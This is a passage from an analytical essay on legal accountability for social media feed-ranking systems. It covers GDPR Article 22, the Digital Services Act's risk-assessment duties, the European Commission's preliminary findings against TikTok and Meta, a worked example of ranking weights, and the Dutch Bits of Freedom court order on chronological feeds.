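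Goldman, who teaches internet law, suspects that Rivera's opinion was originally meant to be the majority's and that Halligan changed sides, though he admits this is speculation. He also thinks the majority won her vote by adding a footnote that limits the ruling to cases where a platform's addictive features harmed someone other than the plaintiff. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group that supported the companies, welcomed the result but told a Buffalo public radio station that New York had still not decided whether platforms can be liable for how they rank and recommend posts. The question is therefore still open for a New York teenager who sues over harm to her own health, and four of the seven judges have already accepted that people can properly allege a platform's addictive design was wrongful.

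## How European law makes platforms answer for the ranking system

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR is unlikely to help a teenager who loses sleep over her feed. The ranking is fully automated, but Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a single ordering of 35 posts seldom has such effects.

### Whether many rankings add up to a decision

Many small effects might together be significant. The EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, repeats the usual test in its draft guidelines on how the GDPR relates to the Digital Services Act (DSA). A decision can count as significant if it could significantly affect someone's behaviour or choices, or have "a prolonged or permanent impact". Suppose the teenager opens TikTok ten times a day, so the app ranks videos for her 3,650 times a year. If it keeps choosing videos about weight loss and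 they gradually make an eating disorder worse, the effect is prolonged, even though no single ranking did much.

She would still have to say which decision she objects to. Her lawyer could cite the SCHUFA case, in which the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision even though the lender's refusal came later. By analogy, the decision would be the platform's profile of her as someone interested in weight loss, and the 3,650 feeds would only apply it. But the court relied on a finding that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and there is no similar evidence that such a profile almost always leads to harm. The profile also changes whenever she watches something, so it is harder to challenge than a score.

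According to Ecommerce Europe, a trade association for online sellers, the draft suggests that Article 22 could cover some recommender systems, the software that selects and orders content. The association asked the board to clarify what happens when such a system has no significant effects. Meta objected more strongly, saying the draft stretches Article 22 to cover routine operations that keep users safe. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*, the board adopted a final version in September 2026. That version may differ from the draft.

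A video's creator may have a better claim than its viewers. The EDPB accepts in its draft that removing a post could significantly affect the person who posted it. A ranking change that cut a professional musician's audience from 100,000 viewers to 1,000 could harm her as much as a removal.

Article 22 would not help the teenager much even if it applied. The platform could ask for her explicit consent, and she would probably give it to keep using the app. She could then demand that an employee review her feed, but the employee would change only one set of videos. The same model would choose the next set unless somebody changed the model or its weights.

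### Duties that cover the whole system

The DSA regulates the ranking system rather than individual rankings. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommender systems use, including which criteria matter most and why. It does not explicitly require them to publish exact weights like those X published in August. A platform that offers several ways of ordering posts must let users switch between them easily on the screen where the posts appear.

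Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services pose to society, including risks to children and to mental health. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and Article 38 requires them to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling.

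The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine based on that figure could reach about $11 billion.

Under Article 34 of the DSA, a very large platform also breaks the law if it never investigates whether its feed harms teenagers, so it cannot use ignorance as an excuse. Philosophers, by contrast, disagree about when a risk manager is to blame for not knowing about errors she never looked into.

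A platform can still comply on paper without learning much. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that TikTok published in 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly seeing similar videos may harm people's wellbeing even if every video follows its rules. But it put this risk in a broad category with long sessions and dangerous challenges, and rated the whole category medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. Isola objects that TikTok provided little information about what people see after a first video on a sensitive subject, such as how often similar videos follow and whether they become more extreme.

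TikTok's main safeguard is a model that spreads out similar videos on such subjects, but TikTok does not specify in the assessment how much repetition the model allows. It based its lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the safeguard applies to videos that TikTok permits, so TikTok can't tell from the number of removals whether it works. If 40 of the 200 videos a girl watches each day are about dieting and two of those break the rules, removing the two still leaves 38. To find out whether the safeguard helps her, TikTok would have to compare her feed with those of similar users for whom it is switched off.

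### The cases against TikTok and Meta

Only a final decision by the Commission establishes that a company broke the law. The Commission can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. By December 2026 it had published three sets of findings on personalised feeds, all preliminary.

The first came in February 2026, two years after the Commission began investigating TikTok, and concerned the allegedly addictive design described earlier. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, the Commission suggested that TikTok gradually disable or limit features such as endless scrolling, enforce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every available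 means.

In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). It thought Meta had not adequately assessed the risks these features pose to people's physical and mental wellbeing. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta disputes the allegations.

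The findings of 6 November, on TikTok's "For You" feed, are the most relevant to ranking because they concern what the algorithm shows people once it has learned their interests, whereas the February findings were about how TikTok keeps people scrolling. The Commission's preliminary view in November was that TikTok didn't adequately assess the risk of "rabbit holes" or do enough to reduce it, and that people still saw too many similar videos despite its efforts to vary the feed. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements "distort our platform's architecture", but the reply, as quoted by NDTV Profit, doesn't identify any particular mistake.

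No final decision had been reported in any of these cases by early December. A separate Meta case shows how one might end. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content. At the end of November 2026 it announced that Meta had promised to let people report it in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make the changes, after which the Commission will close the case without ruling on whether Meta broke the law.

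### What changing the signals would do

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The first two proposals would change the formula that produces the feed.

TikTok has not published its weights, so suppose a simple formula adds 0.01 for each second a girl is likely to watch a video and subtracts the probability that she will press "not interested". If she is likely to watch a dieting video for 30 seconds and there is a 10% chance she will press the button, the video scores 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.20. A football video she is likely to watch for 10 seconds, with a 1% chance that she will press the button, scores 0.09, so the dieting video ranks first.

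If the button counts five times as much, the dieting video's score falls to −0.20 and the football video's to 0.05, so the football video ranks higher. It also ranks higher if the button keeps its original weight and viewing time is ignored, because the dieting video then scores −0.10 and the football video −0.01. Giving the button more weight does little for a girl who never presses it, however long she stares at dieting videos, but ignoring viewing time could help her too.

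Neither change would end rabbit holes. The Commission's account of them, as the Society for Computers & Law summarises it, mentions likes as well as viewing time, and a girl who likes every sad video would still get more of them. A platform can also use viewing time to infer what people enjoy without asking them. If TikTok stops using it, the feed may become duller for people it never harmed. TikTok would have to measure both effects, so the proposal for regular testing is important.

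The Commission has not asked TikTok to ban videos about sadness, which some people make or watch because they want support. If TikTok changes the signals its ranking system uses, people can still look for those videos, though some may still watch too many.

### A Dutch court and the choice of feed

While the Commission was investigating, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom obtained a court order against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but switched back to the personalised one whenever a user closed the app or moved to another section. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator. Bits of Freedom then sued in Amsterdam, using an urgent procedure because Dutch elections were approaching.

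On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the DSA (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The judges reasoned that a user has to take an active step to choose the chronological feed, and doesn't cancel that choice by opening another part of the app. Theywrote that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue", and considered this a "dark pattern", a design that interferes with people's choices, which Article 25 prohibits. They gave Meta two weeks to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easier to find. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

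Meta argued that any order should expire after the elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all, since the order would have expired before the work was finished. But Meta may only have been making every argument available to it, as companies in court often do. The appeal court agreed with Meta that two weeks was too short, and on 28 October it suspended the order until the end of the year. The Dutch voted the next day, so the order came into force too late for the election that had made the case urgent.

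Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, although technical problems delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). At €100,000 a day, the penalty would reach the new maximum in 100 days, rather than 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

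By then, in the appeal, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding and planned to dispute it in full proceedings, so the finding is provisional. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

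The order protects a user's choice without requiring her to show that the personalised feed harmed her. It does nothing for people who keep that feed, probably the great majority. Some of them may have kept it because the setting for switching didn't last. Researchers could test this by comparing how many people use the chronological feed in the Netherlands and in neighbouring countries, where Meta did not have to make the change.

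Meta also argued that the Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should handle the issue. It has a practical point, because courts in the 27 member states could order different designs. But Fabbri considers the argument legally unsound and notes that the Commission has not explained in detail how platforms should comply with Article 27. Bits of Freedom got a court ruling within six months of its complaint to the Irish regulator, and Dutch users would probably have waited longer if regulators alone could act.

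### Acting on a risk without proving an injury

An experiment might find that a feed makes more teenagers sleep badly, but it couldn't show which of them the feed had harmed. Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that the platform failed to assess the risk properly or to take effective measures against it, but doesn't have to identify the teenagers who were harmed. This approach suits feed ranking because the designers choose weights for millions of people and never see an individual feed.

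An injured teenager gets no money from a fine. The DSA lets users seek compensation under EU and national law for damage caused by a breach, but she would have to prove that the breach harmed her in particular, the same difficulty people face in American courts. A final decision against the platform might help her prove that it did something wrong, but not that this caused her injury.

The DSA also relies heavily on what the Commission can find out, because the platform writes its own risk assessment and holds most of the data. The Commission needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. According to Fabbri, in August 2025 it was still looking for outside specialists to model how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they use the controls. The Commission had been investigating TikTok for almost 33 months when it published its findings on the "For You" feed, and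 it had still not made a final decision.

The DSA requires "effective" measures but does not specify how many similar videos are too many. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to criticise a platform's design and wait for its response, because companies could easily dispute the technical details of any design the Commission proposed. This approach lets platforms, which know their systems best, find their own solutions, but it also lets them make a small change and wait for the next complaint. Isola would judge a safeguard by whether it reduces how often, and for how long, people receive harmful runs of similar videos. Platforms can measure this, and if the Commission demanded the figures, TikTok could no longer rely on the number of videos it had removed.
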